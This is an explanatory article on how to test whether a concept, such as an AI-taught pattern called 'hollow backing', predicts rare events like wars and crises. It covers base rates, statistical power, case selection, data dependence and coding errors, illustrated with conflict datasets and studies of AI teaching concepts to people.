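# Testing Whether a Concept Predicts Wars, Crises and Other Rare Events When There Are Few Cases

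## Why a few wars and crises cannot easily show that a concept is real

Political scientists, intelligence analysts and, more recently, AI systems propose concepts for predicting wars, international crises and sudden reversals of policy. A concept here is a category or idea that sorts cases and implies that the cases it picks out have a different chance of some outcome. An example is "crises in which both sides have nuclear weapons", together with the claim that such crises end in war less often than others. To test a concept, a researcher compares what it implied with what happened. This is routine for frequent outcomes such as loan defaults, because a large bank sees thousands a year. Wars are rare, so after a handful of cases a sound concept and a worthless one can easily have the same record. The methods for telling them apart come from statistics, conflict research, clinical prediction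 and the evaluation of AI forecasters.

Suppose an AI system has worked through a century of diplomatic records and teaches a group of analysts a concept it calls "hollow backing", in which a state's allies pledge support more and more loudly in public while they quietly stop planning with its military. Crises with this pattern are supposed to be more likely to escalate into sustained fighting. The analysts judged each of the last five crises while it was still open, and flagged two as fitting the concept and therefore more likely to escalate. One of those two escalated. The other did not, and neither did the three unflagged crises, so the analysts' judgments matched the outcome in four of the five.

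### What four out of five is worth

Being right four times out of five shows very little on its own, because an analyst who had never heard of hollow backing and answered "no escalation" every time would have done just as well. That answer scores well because of the *base rate*, which is how often the outcome occurs among comparable cases before anyone uses the concept. If one crisis in five escalates, always answering "no" will be right 80% of the time but will never give warning of a war. The number of right answers is therefore a poor score for rare events, so it helps to look at the flagged cases separately. Here, one flagged crisis escalated, which was a hit, and the other passed quietly, which was a *false alarm*.

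A correct prediction may be luck. The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as good as the one observed if the concept had no predictive value. If a concept flags two of five crises as likely to escalate, and the only one that escalates is among them, the p-value is 0.4, because two flags placed at random would include that crisis two times in five. By convention, researchers look for a p-value below 0.05.

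This is not evidence against hollow backing, though. *Statistical power* is the chance that a test detects a real effect of a given size, and here it was zero. The best record five crises could have produced is two escalations, with those two crises flagged and no others. There are ten ways to place two flags on five crises, so random flagging would match that record one time in ten, which is too often for any concept to have passed the test.

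The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable an observation is if the concept is real than if it is not. Suppose the claim is that half of flagged crises escalate, compared with one in ten of the others. The five outcomes then had a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9³, or about 0.18. If the flag means nothing and every crisis has the same one-in-five chance of escalating, the probability was 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or about 0.08. The ratio is 2.2. Someone who thought beforehand that hollow backing had one chance in twenty of being real should now give it about one in ten, which is still too low to justify a major change in policy.

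All this assumes that the five crises were not used to form the concept. If the AI had formed it by studying them, the record would be even weaker evidence because of *overfitting*, which means shaping an idea to coincidences in the cases at hand. For instance, if the crisis that escalated was the only one of the five that began in winter, or the only one over a river, either description would fit all five cases perfectly. The usual protection is a *held-out test*, which scores the concept only on resolved cases (cases with a known and agreed outcome) that were not used to form, choose or teach it. A researcher might form the concept on crises before 1990 and score it on later ones.

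### How a machine can teach people a concept

The best-known demonstration of an AI teaching experts something new comes from chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero, a program that had reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, for ideas that human players did not have. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge and represented it as a vector, a direction among the numbers the network computes when choosing a move. To find one, they compared a line of play the program chose with lines it had searched and rated lower, then solved for the sparsest vector that scored higher all along the chosen line than along the others.

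The next step kept only concepts that could be taught to an earlier, weaker version of the network, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then dropped 27.1% of the remaining concepts because patterns in human games could account for them about as well as patterns in AlphaZero's own games.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then went through three phases. First they solved puzzles in which the concept pointed to the best plan. Next they studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's continuations, with no name or verbal explanation for the concept. Finally they solved new puzzles drawn from the same concepts. Puzzles were randomly assigned to the first or last phase, so the last phase was a held-out test.

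| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the four players went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51. All four improved, which is encouraging, but the evidence is weaker when broken down by concept. Of the 13 concepts, each taught to a single player, scores rose on eight, stayed level on three and fell on two. If teaching did nothing and rises and falls were equally likely, eight or more of the ten changes would still be rises about 5.5% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, since whole-number changes in this pattern cannot give much less than 0.32, but the gain would be significant even with the larger error. The bigger weakness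 is that nobody took the second set of puzzles without the teaching. The players may simply have learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility themselves and call the result a proof of concept.

Later studies added the comparison group. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, had 1,155 people play a game in which the best strategy was to accept early losses for larger gains later. The players formed 30 groups of five "generations", each learning from the one before, and half of the groups had three machine players in the first generation only. In the groups without machines, one of the 600 people found the strategy. In the groups with machines, people in every group learned it, and in nine of the 15 groups they were still using it in the last generation.

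Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) had a less encouraging result in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*. They taught people how to choose the most informative test when looking for a fault in an electrical circuit. One group learned from examples alone, one also read explanations written by language models, and one read short explanations by experts. The model-written explanations gave no advantage over learning from examples alone, even though other language models had rated them highly. The experts' explanations helped, but only for learners who had started out stronger. So if an AI rated its own lesson on hollow backing highly, that would not be evidence that the analysts had understood it.

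The newest experiment mainly illustrates low statistical power. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (August 2026), 38 people played a cooperative game with a trained software agent, some with explanations of its behaviour and some without. Players without explanations scored somewhat higher (p = 0.136), while players with them improved somewhat faster (p = 0.087). Based on the reported statistics, a true difference of half a standard deviation had only about a 30% chance of reaching significance, so explanations may have helped, hurt or done nothing.

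### Understanding a concept and the truth of it

The chess study counted a puzzle as solved when the grandmaster found AlphaZero's move, so it measured agreement with AlphaZero. This hardly matters in chess, because AlphaZero's record of wins shows its strength, which makes agreement with it a fair proxy for being right. An AI that teaches analysts a concept about alliances has no such record, so researchers have to test separately whether the analysts have understood the concept and whether the concept is true of the world.

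It is easy to test whether people understand a machine's concept, because the test doesn't require any real events. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, treat the concept as a function that gives each case a label. A learner predicts the labels of new cases, and the tester compares them with the machine's own. The AI can write 500 fictional crises and label every one, and if the analysts agree with it on 90%, the margin of error is under three percentage points either way. But only real outcomes are evidence of whether the concept is true. People can learn to sort their acquaintances by star sign without a single mistake, and the sorting will still predict nothing about their lives.

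*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes that the strongest test is whether scientists taught by an AI can solve problems, predict observations or design experiments that they could not before. This test is demanding, and it is a good one where cases are plentiful. However, it tests the concept and the teaching together. If analysts forecast wars no better after being taught the concept, it may be false, or it may be true and badly taught.

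A strong concept can look weak if analysts only half understand it. Suppose that crises with hollow backing have a 50% chance of escalating, that other crises have a 10% chance, and that a quarter of all crises fit the pattern. Suppose also that analysts flag three-quarters of the crises that fit and, mistakenly, a quarter of those that do not. The crises they flag will escalate 30% of the time and the rest 14%, a difference that a short test will probably miss. A successful test can also mislead, because a course on hollow backing might improve forecasts merely by getting people to read more about alliances.

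In one case from cancer research, the two tests came one after the other. Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, trained a program on 3,652 cases to predict survival from images of tumour tissue. When they looked for what drove its predictions, the visual feature most strongly tied to high risk was small clumps of abnormal tumour cells next to fat. People shown the feature could then identify it with 87.0% to 95.5% accuracy, measured against the program's grouping of the images, which more or less settled that people could understand it.

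L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*, tested whether the feature predicted death among patients from a different hospital in a different country. Two pathologists learned the feature and scored the tumours of 258 patients without knowing who had died. The team had calculated in advance that it needed at least 250 cases for statistical power above 0.8, assuming the feature multiplied the death rate by 2.5. The estimate was only 1.55, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.07 to 2.25 and a p-value of 0.02.

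That result rests on 123 deaths from any cause. Only 36 patients had a recorded death from the cancer itself. For those deaths the estimated effect was larger, at 1.86, but the interval ran from 0.95 to 3.62, which includes no effect. Both analyses used the same patients, pathologists and feature, so the rarer outcome was enough to make the result inconclusive. *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* has since reported further support for the feature, which closely resembles a marker that pathologists had established independently and that also predicts survival.

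### How many cases history supplies

A researcher who doubts the tumour result can look for data from another hospital, but the number of wars available to study is nearly fixed. The Correlates of War Project's *COW War Data, 1816–2007* (2010) lists 95 wars between states, about one every two years. The International Crisis Behavior Project, which catalogues confrontations whether or not they end in war, lists 512 crises from 1918 to 2021, about five a year. By comparison, Schut and colleagues used 17,184 chess positions in one preliminary calculation, and AlphaZero could have produced more by playing more games.

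There is less usable evidence than even these totals suggest. Scholars dispute how to code some of the wars, and several crises in one long rivalry are not independent pieces of evidence the way several patients are. If an AI is trained on written history, its training data also includes the outcomes of nearly all these wars and crises, so it is hard to treat any of them as held out. Waiting for new cases avoids that problem but is slow. If a quarter of crises fit hollow backing, about a dozen such crises would occur in ten years.

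With so few cases, the order of work matters. The tester begins by writing the concept down as a claim that can fail and counting the independent cases that bear on it. The tester then establishes the base rate and the rival forecast, which is the best forecast available without the concept and the one it has to beat. The next step is to calculate how many cases a fair test needs and check whether enough exist before using any of them. Before scoring starts, the tester also has to block leakage, meaning any route by which knowledge of the outcomes could reach the concept, its author or its users, and fix the choice of concept so that nobody can pick a lucky one afterwards. The tester then scores the outcomes one case at a time, updating the odds by each case's likelihood ratio. If the outcomes don't settle the question, as they often don't, evidence from other domains and from within each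 case may reduce the uncertainty. Finally, the tester decides what uses of the concept the result permits, while testing continues.

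## State the concept as a claim that can fail, and count the independent cases

The claim "hollow backing makes escalation more likely" is too loose to test. If a crisis flagged for hollow backing passes quietly, the concept's defenders can say that the fighting is still to come, that a border skirmish was the escalation, or that the flag only raised the odds a little. The tester rules out these replies by writing down, before anyone looks at the outcomes, what counts as escalation, who decides whether it occurred, what counts as one case, which cases are in the test, how long the forecast runs, and how probable escalation is with and without the flag.

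### The outcome, the case and the time window

"Sustained fighting" could mean a week of shelling or a world war, so the claim needs a threshold, preferably one that somebody else drew up for another purpose. Researchers usually call a conflict between states a war once it has killed 1,000 people in battle. The Correlates of War Project also lists wars between pairs of states. It includes a pair if the two fought sustained battles in such a war, and if each either lost at least 100 people in battle with the other or sent at least 1,000 troops against it. The project dates these wars from the first battle to the last and ignores declarations of war. Whoever applies the threshold should not know which crises the analysts flagged.

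Experts can disagree badly over which cases count. In the 1980s Paul Huth and Bruce Russett identified 58 crises in which one state had tried to deter an attack on another, and judged that the threat had worked in 34. According to Fearon (2002), Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein held that only 10 of the 58 belonged on the list. Lebow and Stein complained in *Deterrence* that researchers had paid too little attention to whether their data were valid and reliable. Even if the success rate had stayed at 59%, cutting the list to 10 would have widened the margin of error from about 13 percentage points either way to about 30.

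The choice of unit affects how many times the same success is counted. *Near crises in world politics* (Iakhnis and James, 2019) reports that the International Crisis Behavior Project had recorded 476 international crises by the end of 2015. These included 1,052 "foreign policy crises", one for each state whose leaders felt threatened. The Cuban missile crisis is one international crisis but three foreign policy crises, for the Soviet Union, the United States and Cuba. An analyst who judged it correctly would have one success if counting international crises and three if counting foreign policy crises.

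Many conflict researchers instead use the *dyad-year*, one pair of countries in one year. Steve Miller, a political scientist who works on conflict data, points out that France and Italy had three separate militarized disputes in 1860. A dataset with one yes-or-no entry per pair per year records all three as a single "yes", and this happens more than 500 times in the standard data. Hollow backing describes a crisis, so the natural unit for testing it is the international crisis, with one judgment for each.

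Miller's other example shows why the time window matters. The standard data include a dispute between India and Pakistan that began in 1993 and became the Kargil War in 1999. A few dozen people died between 1993 and 1996, and the total approached 1,000 only after the skirmishes of 1999. An analyst who predicted in 1993 that the dispute would become a war would have been wrong with a one-year window and right with a ten-year window. Without a window, the prediction could never fail, because war could always come later.

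### Which cases belong in the test

The test also needs cases in which the predicted event did not happen, and the right ones depend on which step towards war the concept is supposed to predict. For a concept that predicts crises, the natural non-events are the 86 "near crises" collected by Iakhnis and James, in which leaders saw a threat to basic values and had limited time to respond but did not think fighting had become more likely. For a concept that predicts war once a crisis has begun, the non-events are the crises that did not lead to war.

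A concept can fail to predict one step toward war but still help predict the next. The Middle East accounted for 17% of the near crises and 15% of the crises, so knowing the region would not have helped predict which confrontations became crises. But among crises, Iakhnis and James estimated that being in the Middle East raised the chance of full-scale war from 3.9% to 8.1%, with the other factors held at typical values.

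Quiet cases are also harder to find. Iakhnis and James warn that they have probably missed some near crises, especially in the early decades and in Africa, where press coverage was thin. Researchers can just as easily include too many cases. A crisis in which no state has an ally cannot involve hollow backing. If such crises rarely escalate, adding them will make the hollow-backing flag seem to predict escalation when it is only detecting whether any state has an ally. The test of hollow backing should therefore cover only crises in which at least one state has an ally.

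Finally, "more likely" has to be replaced with two probabilities. The example so far has used a 50% chance of escalation for flagged crises and 10% for the rest. Together with the share of crises flagged, these figures imply an overall escalation rate, which analysts can compare with the historical rate before any testing. If they flag a quarter of crises, the implied rate is 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20%. If they flag half, it is 30%, which the historical rate may already rule out.

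Put together, the claim might read:

> For every international crisis that begins after 1 January 2027 and involves a state with a treaty ally, analysts decide within 30 days whether the crisis shows hollow backing. If it does, there is a 50% chance that two of the states involved will be at war within the next 12 months, as the Correlates of War Project defines war between pairs of states. If it does not, the chance is 10%.

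### The forecaster's dilemma

People seldom go back to check warnings of disasters that never came. After the 2008 financial crisis, newspapers celebrated the economists who had predicted it and paid much less attention to how often they had predicted crises that never happened. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) showed that if evaluators score only the cases in which disaster struck, always predicting disaster becomes a good strategy, and a forecaster who gives honest probabilities will look worse than one who exaggerates.

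They showed this with 10,000 simulated outcomes that averaged zero. One forecaster knew everything that anyone could know in advance. An "extremist" knew just as much but added 2.5 to every forecast. Over all the outcomes, the first forecaster had an average error of 0.64 and the extremist 2.51. On the highest 5% of outcomes, however, the extremist's average error was lower, at 1.16 against 1.35.

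A researcher who studies only wars makes the same mistake. Suppose she reads the history of 20 wars and finds hollow backing before 15 of them, or 75%. If hollow backing also came before 75% of the crises that ended peacefully, it doesn't help her predict which crises will end in war.

The problem still affects how scientists compare AI systems. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared three AI weather models with HRES, a leading European model based on physics, on record-breaking heat, cold and wind in 2022. HRES generally came first when they scored only the occasions on which a record was broken, but it did considerably worse than all three AI models on forecasts several days ahead when the score also penalized false alarms.

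The error rates they report for heat explain the reversal. For every 100 heat records that occurred, the models did roughly as follows:

| Model | Records forecast | Correct | False alarms | Records missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 152 | 53 | 99 | 47 |
| GraphCast (AI) | 60 | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Aurora (AI) | 38 | 27 | 11 | 73 |
| Pangu-Weather (AI) | 37 | 18 | 18 | 82 |

HRES caught the most records partly because it forecast so many. The second score doesn't establish that the AI models are better, because it penalizes a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss. When Biegert and colleagues separated how informative the forecasts were from how often each model forecast a record, they found that all four models were about equally informative. The rankings mostly reflected how readily each model forecast a record. A tester who plans to score flags as simply right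 or wrong therefore has to decide beforehand how many false alarms are as bad as one missed war.

Sorting cases by outcome misleads even when the forecast probabilities are correct. If an analyst correctly gives flagged crises a 50% chance of escalating and other crises 10%, and a quarter of crises are flagged, then 62.5% of the crises that escalate will have been flagged. The analyst's average forecast will be 35% for the crises that escalate and about 16% for those that do not. A critic who looked only at the crises that escalated would therefore think the forecasts were too low, while one who looked only at the others would think they were too high. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) contains a general argument that splitting forecasts by outcome creates this bias.

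Testers can avoid this problem by sorting crises by forecast instead, as Lerch and colleagues recommend. They check whether about half of the crises that analysts gave a 50% chance of escalating did escalate, and whether about a tenth of those given a 10% chance did.

### Keeping every war and a sample of the peace

Including the cases without an event can take a long time, because a researcher might need weeks in the archives for each crisis to find out whether two allies had stopped planning together. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, showed that researchers can avoid most of this work by keeping every event and drawing a random sample of the non-events, usually no more than two to five times as many as there are events.

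Their example had 303,814 dyad-years since the Second World War, of which 1,042 were at war. A researcher who kept all of those and added three peaceful dyad-years for each would need to study 4,168, or 1.4% of the total. Sampling this way loses little precision because the number of events limits a study more than the number of rows does (Allison 2012, *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*).

But the sample makes war look far too common. If a concept flagged 60% of the events and 20% of the non-events, it would flag 625 dyad-years at war and 625 at peace in the sample, so half of the flagged cases would be wars. In the full data it would flag the same 625 at war and about 60,550 at peace, so only 1% of the flagged cases would be wars. The concept flags the same shares of events and non-events in both datasets, and the ratio between those shares is 3 in both. The sample distorts only the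 probability of war, which the researcher can correct.

King and Zeng give the correction for *logistic regression*, a standard method that adds up the effects of several predictors on the logarithm of the odds. Its intercept is the log odds when every predictor is zero. The researcher fits the model to the sample as usual, leaves the effects of the predictors alone, and changes only the intercept:

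corrected intercept = estimated intercept − ln[((1 − τ) / τ) × (ȳ / (1 − ȳ))]

Here τ is the share of events in the full population and ȳ is their share in the sample. With τ at 0.0034 and ȳ at 0.25, the researcher subtracts 4.57, which divides the odds by 97. A flagged case with even odds in the sample then has odds of 1 to 97, a probability of about 1%, which matches the direct count.

This design selects cases by their outcome, but it avoids the forecaster's dilemma because the non-events stay in the analysis and the correction restores their true weight. It depends on otherwise selecting events and non-events in the same way. King and Zeng describe a study that violates this condition by comparing liver cancer patients from a local hospital with a random sample of Americans without the disease. Besides having cancer, the patients differ in having sought medical care and found the right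 specialist.

Uneven historical records create the equivalent danger for hollow backing. Historians have searched the years before major wars for details as small as an abandoned staff meeting, but few have searched as closely before crises that ended without war. Analysts could then find more hollow backing before wars simply because there is more to read. One protection is to give them files of similar length and detail for both kinds of case.

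King and Zeng also found that ordinary logistic regression underestimates the probability of rare events in small samples. By their rough formula for a simple case, the estimated odds of war would be about 9% too low in a sample of 100 crises with five wars. Their software corrects this as well, though with so few wars the error is small compared with the general uncertainty.

### How many independent cases there are

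A list of 40 crises may provide far less evidence than 40 independent tests. Germany's war with Poland in 1939 and its war with Britain are two entries in a dataset of country pairs, but Britain declared war because Germany had invaded Poland. A concept that predicted the invasion would get credit for both wars.

In *Dyadic Clustering in International Relations*, Carlson, Incerti and Aronow (2021) reanalysed 22 studies of pairs of countries or organizations from a leading journal. None of the main analyses had accounted for links between pairs that shared a member. Accounting for these links made the standard errors 1.74 times as large on average. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of cases, this is roughly equivalent to each study having a third as many cases as it appeared to have. About two-thirds of the statistically significant results stayed significant.

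In data on militarized conflict between pairs of countries from 1885 to 1991, Aronow, Samii and Assenova found that some standard errors grew about tenfold once they accounted for repeated observations of the same pair and for pairs that share a country (*Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data*, 2013). For those estimates, a hundred cases in the data carry about as much information as one independent case. Erikson, Pinto and Rader warn in *Dyadic Analysis in International Relations* (2014) that researchers who ignore these links greatly overstate the power of their tests.

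The correction used by Carlson and colleagues can be unreliable in small samples, so a tester with a few dozen crises may do better with a simpler calculation. The *design effect* is the factor by which dependence between cases inflates the variance of an estimate:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of cases in each cluster, such as a rivalry, a region or a single large war, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between outcomes in the same cluster. It is 0 if crises in the same rivalry are no more alike than crises in different rivalries, and 1 if crises in the same rivalry always end the same way. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent cases that would carry as much information.

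Suppose the 40 crises come from eight rivalries with five crises each, and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the effective sample size is 40 / 2.2, or about 18. More crises from the same eight rivalries would add less and less, and could never raise the effective sample size above 8 / 0.3, or about 27. Adding one crisis from a new rivalry would increase it more than adding several from an existing one.

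Uneven clusters are worse. If 20 of the 40 crises belong to a single rivalry and the other 20 are unrelated, a simple average over all 40 is only as precise as an average over about 10 independent cases. Dropping 19 of the 20 related crises would be better, because it would leave 21 independent ones. Keeping all 40 but giving the whole rivalry the weight of about three cases would be better still, with an effective sample size of about 23.

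All these figures depend on ρ, which nobody can estimate well from a few dozen cases, so a tester should calculate the effective sample size for several values of ρ. In the example with eight equal rivalries, it is 29 if ρ is 0.1 and 13 if ρ is 0.5. The formula also assumes that the concept flags either all the crises in a rivalry or none of them. If it flags only some, the tester can compare crises within the same rivalry, which usually loses less information. But crises in different rivalries may still share a decade or a superpower patron, which the formula does not account for.

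### Errors in the historical record

Even the list of wars is open to dispute. Reiter, Stam and Horowitz (2014), in *A Revised Look at Interstate Wars, 1816–2007*, checked the 95 wars between states on the Correlates of War Project's list against the project's own rules. For more than 30% of them, they concluded that the list needed revision on whether the war took place at all, who fought in it, who started it or how it ended. They also split the largest wars into their component parts, which records more accurately who fought whom but adds rows without adding independent cases.

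Lists of smaller conflicts have similar problems. Gibler, Miller and Little, in *An Analysis of the Militarized Interstate Dispute (MID) Dataset, 1816-2001*, spent five years trying to reproduce the standard list of military disputes between states. They recommended dropping 251 disputes, more than a tenth of the total, because they could find no military incident or because the list already included the dispute under another entry. They recommended major changes to another 234. These revisions should make little difference to findings about how disputes begin. But when they repeated three studies of how disputes escalate, how long they last and whether the other side responds with force, the estimates changed substantially, and some conclusions reversed. Hollow backing is a claim about escalation, so errors in the list could change the result of a test of it.

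Other disagreements are about definitions. For the 19th and early 20th centuries, the Correlates of War Project used recognition by Britain and France to decide which countries counted as states. Gleditsch's *A Revised List of Wars Between and Within Independent States, 1816-2002* uses a broader list of states and so includes more wars. For civil wars, Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl (2019) note in *Sovereignty Rupture as a Central Concept in Quantitative Measures of Civil War* that results are sensitive to small changes in coding.

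Mistakes can also occur after the coding is finished. Iakhnis and James write that only 20% of crises were between states with a common border, and call this slightly surprising. But by their own count, 321 of the 470 crises were, which is 68%. The percentages for neighbouring and distant states seem to have been swapped.

When events are few, one changed label can decide the result. Suppose analysts flag five of 20 crises, four of the 20 escalate to war, and three of those four are among the flagged. Flags placed at random would do this well about 3% of the time, so the result passes the usual 5% threshold. If a historian then shows that one of the three never reached the threshold for war, the p-value rises to 14%. A sensible precaution is to choose one list of wars for the main test in advance, then report whether the result also holds on a rival list.

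### Whether different people flag the same cases

Before using any outcomes, the tester also gives several analysts the same files, all ending on the date by which the analysts must decide, and asks them to judge the cases separately. If they flag different crises, there is no single concept to test.

The project on near crises used a similar procedure. Two researchers searched each month of news independently, and everyone had to explain in writing how a proposed case met the definition. In a pilot, they agreed more than 85% of the time before they discussed the cases. The timing matters because agreement after a discussion may only mean that the most confident person persuaded the others.

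Raw agreement between analysts can make a rarely applied concept look more reliable than it is. Two analysts who each flag a quarter of crises at random will agree 62.5% of the time, mostly on crises that neither flagged. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Agreement of 85% then gives a respectable kappa of (0.85 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.6. If each analyst flags only a tenth of crises, chance agreement rises to 82%, and the same 85% gives a kappa of just 0.17.

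Inconsistent flagging makes a good concept look weak, as with the analysts who only half understood hollow backing. Take again a concept that, when applied correctly, flags 60% of events and 20% of non-events, a ratio of 3. Now suppose that analysts get 20% of their judgments wrong, whatever the outcome. They will flag 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of events, barely fewer than before, but 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of non-events, so the ratio falls to 1.75.

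The tester can estimate this loss from the agreement rate. If two analysts each make mistakes independently in 20% of cases, they will agree on 68%, because both will be right in 64% and both wrong in 4%. By the same calculation, 85% agreement implies that each is wrong in about 8% of cases, which cuts the ratio from 3 to about 2.3. The true loss may be larger, since analysts who took the same course may share a misunderstanding and agree on the wrong answer.

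If agreement is poor, the tester can rewrite the definition, for example by saying how many cancelled exercises count as having stopped planning, and try again with new files. The tester can repeat this as often as necessary without using up any test cases, as long as nobody has looked at the outcomes.

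## Set the base rate and the rival forecast the concept must beat

Once several analysts can agree on which crises show hollow backing, the tester still needs to know how often crises usually escalate. If 30% of flagged crises escalate, the flag is valuable when the usual rate is 5% and worthless when it is 30%. The tester also has to estimate the usual rate from few events, and reasonable people can get very different figures.

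### Estimating a rate from a handful of events

In the running example, one of the last five crises escalated, which gives a simple base rate of 20%. The same method would give a rate of zero to anything that has not happened yet. *Laplace's rule of succession* avoids this by adding two imaginary cases to the record, one with the outcome and one without. If an outcome has occurred s times in n cases, the rule estimates its chance in the next case as (s + 1) / (n + 2). For the five crises, that is 2/7, or 29%. Norton, a philosopher of science, recounts that Laplace used the rule to set the odds for a bet on the next day's sunrise, based on five thousand years of sunrises.

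Five cases can establish little about a base rate, and a single figure doesn't show that uncertainty. The *Jeffreys interval* gives a range instead. It starts from a prior that leans slightly towards rates near 0 and 1, updates it on the data, and keeps the middle 95% of the result. In a spreadsheet, the lower limit for s escalations in n crises is BETA.INV(0.025, s + 0.5, n − s + 0.5), and the upper limit replaces 0.025 with 0.975. For one escalation in five crises, the range is 2% to 63%. Even with 20 escalations in 100 crises, it is still as wide as 13% to 29%.

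When events have no natural number of trials, the base rate is a count per unit of time. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) counts five wars between states with at least 26,625 battle deaths from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. If such wars arrive independently at a constant rate, the number in a given period follows a Poisson distribution. The *exact Poisson interval* (95%) for k events then runs from CHISQ.INV(0.025, 2k)/2 to CHISQ.INV(0.975, 2k + 2)/2. For five events, the interval for the expected number is 1.6 to 11.7, so the true rate could be anywhere from one large war every 39 years to one every five and a half.

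When k is zero, the *rule of three* puts the upper bound on the yearly rate at roughly 3/n after n quiet years. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For example, nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which makes about 80 quiet years. If the chance of an attack were p each year, the chance of 80 quiet years in a row would be (1 − p)⁸⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 3.7%, so any higher rate would make the record surprising. The rule gives nearly the same bound, 3/80 or 3.75%, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. At 3.75% a year, a nuclear attack would be more likely than not within the next 20 years, so 80 quiet years cannot rule out a rate that most people would find alarming.

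Drug researchers use the same rule when a trial finds no case of a feared side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends also asking how thoroughly researchers looked for it. The same question applies to diplomatic history, where a record may show no secret mobilizations only because the archives are still closed.

Laplace's rule gives different answers depending on the unit of time. Suppose two states signed a treaty five years ago and have not fought since. The rule puts the chance that they will fight in the next five years at 33% if the past five years count as one case, 45% if each year is a case, and 50% if each day is. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, suggest that after n years without an event, the chance of one in the next m years should be m / (n + m), which is 50% here in any unit.

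The correction makes the answer consistent, but 50% is far too high for two ordinary states. In King and Zeng's data, only 0.34% of dyad-years involved war. Laplace's rule assumes we know nothing about the rate before we start counting, but we already know something about how often wars occur. The rule suits an outcome unlike any other on record. Otherwise, the rate among comparable cases is a much better starting point.

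The rule also cannot support a concept that implies something will never happen. Wagenmakers and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, point out that it gives "never" a probability of zero however long the quiet lasts. In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed an alternative that gives "never" a positive prior probability. If that prior is one half, 80 quiet years raise the probability to 99%. The same record can therefore put "never" at 0% or 99%, depending on an assumption made before seeing the data. A tester should instead ask for a low rate, which the data can contradict.

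### Two base rates for one crisis

Comparable cases form a *reference class*, and most crises belong to several. For example, an analyst estimating the chance that the 2025 clashes between Thailand and Cambodia would become a war could start with Uppsala University's count of the world's armed conflicts, *UCDP* (2026). It lists 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, of which 13 (20%) killed at least 1,000 people in battle that year. The share was similar in 2024, at 11 of 61. But the analyst could also look at international crises, where Iakhnis and James put the chance of full-scale war outside the Middle East at 3.9%.

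Both classes are defensible, but their rates differ by a factor of five. The Uppsala conflicts resemble the border clashes in that people were already being killed. However, most are between a government and rebels, and the 13 wars include some that began years earlier, such as Russia's war against Ukraine. So 20% is the share of conflicts that were wars, which is higher than the chance that a new clash will become one. The international crises are confrontations between states, as this one was, but some involved no shooting, so 3.9% is probably too low.

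The choice of base rate changes the probability of escalation that a flag implies. The claim about hollow backing gave flagged crises a 50% chance of escalating and the others 10%, which implied a base rate of 20%. Suppose the true base rate is 3.9% and flagged crises are still five times as likely to escalate as the others. A flagged crisis then has about a 10% chance of escalating and an unflagged one about 2%. The concept would be just as informative about relative risk, but a government that prepared for war at every flag would be wrong about nine times in ten.

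The best reference class is usually past crises that meet the claim's own entry rules, with escalation defined in the same way. For hollow backing, this means international crises that involved a state with a treaty ally, each followed for 12 months. If that leaves too few events for a useful estimate, the tester can widen the class and report the result for each reasonable choice. The tester has to make these choices before seeing the outcomes, because an enthusiast for the concept could otherwise keep trying classes until one made the flagged crises look unusually dangerous.

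### False alarms when events are rare

At a base rate of 1%, always answering "no war" is right 99% of the time, and a useful concept can easily score worse. Suppose there are 10 wars in 1,000 cases, and the concept has a *sensitivity* of 80%, meaning that it flags 80% of the wars, and a *specificity* of 90%, meaning that it leaves 90% of the other cases unflagged:

| | War | No war | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
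| Flagged | 8 | 99 | 107 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 891 | 893 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only 8 of the 107 flags (7.5%) are right. Accuracy is 89.9%, nine points lower than always answering "no war" would achieve. Yet a flagged case is more than 30 times as likely to end in war as an unflagged one, so the flags are useful for prompting low-effort responses, such as assigning another analyst. For half of the flags to be right, specificity would have to rise from 90% to about 99.2%. When events are this rare, small improvements in specificity raise the share of correct flags far more than catching the two missed wars would.

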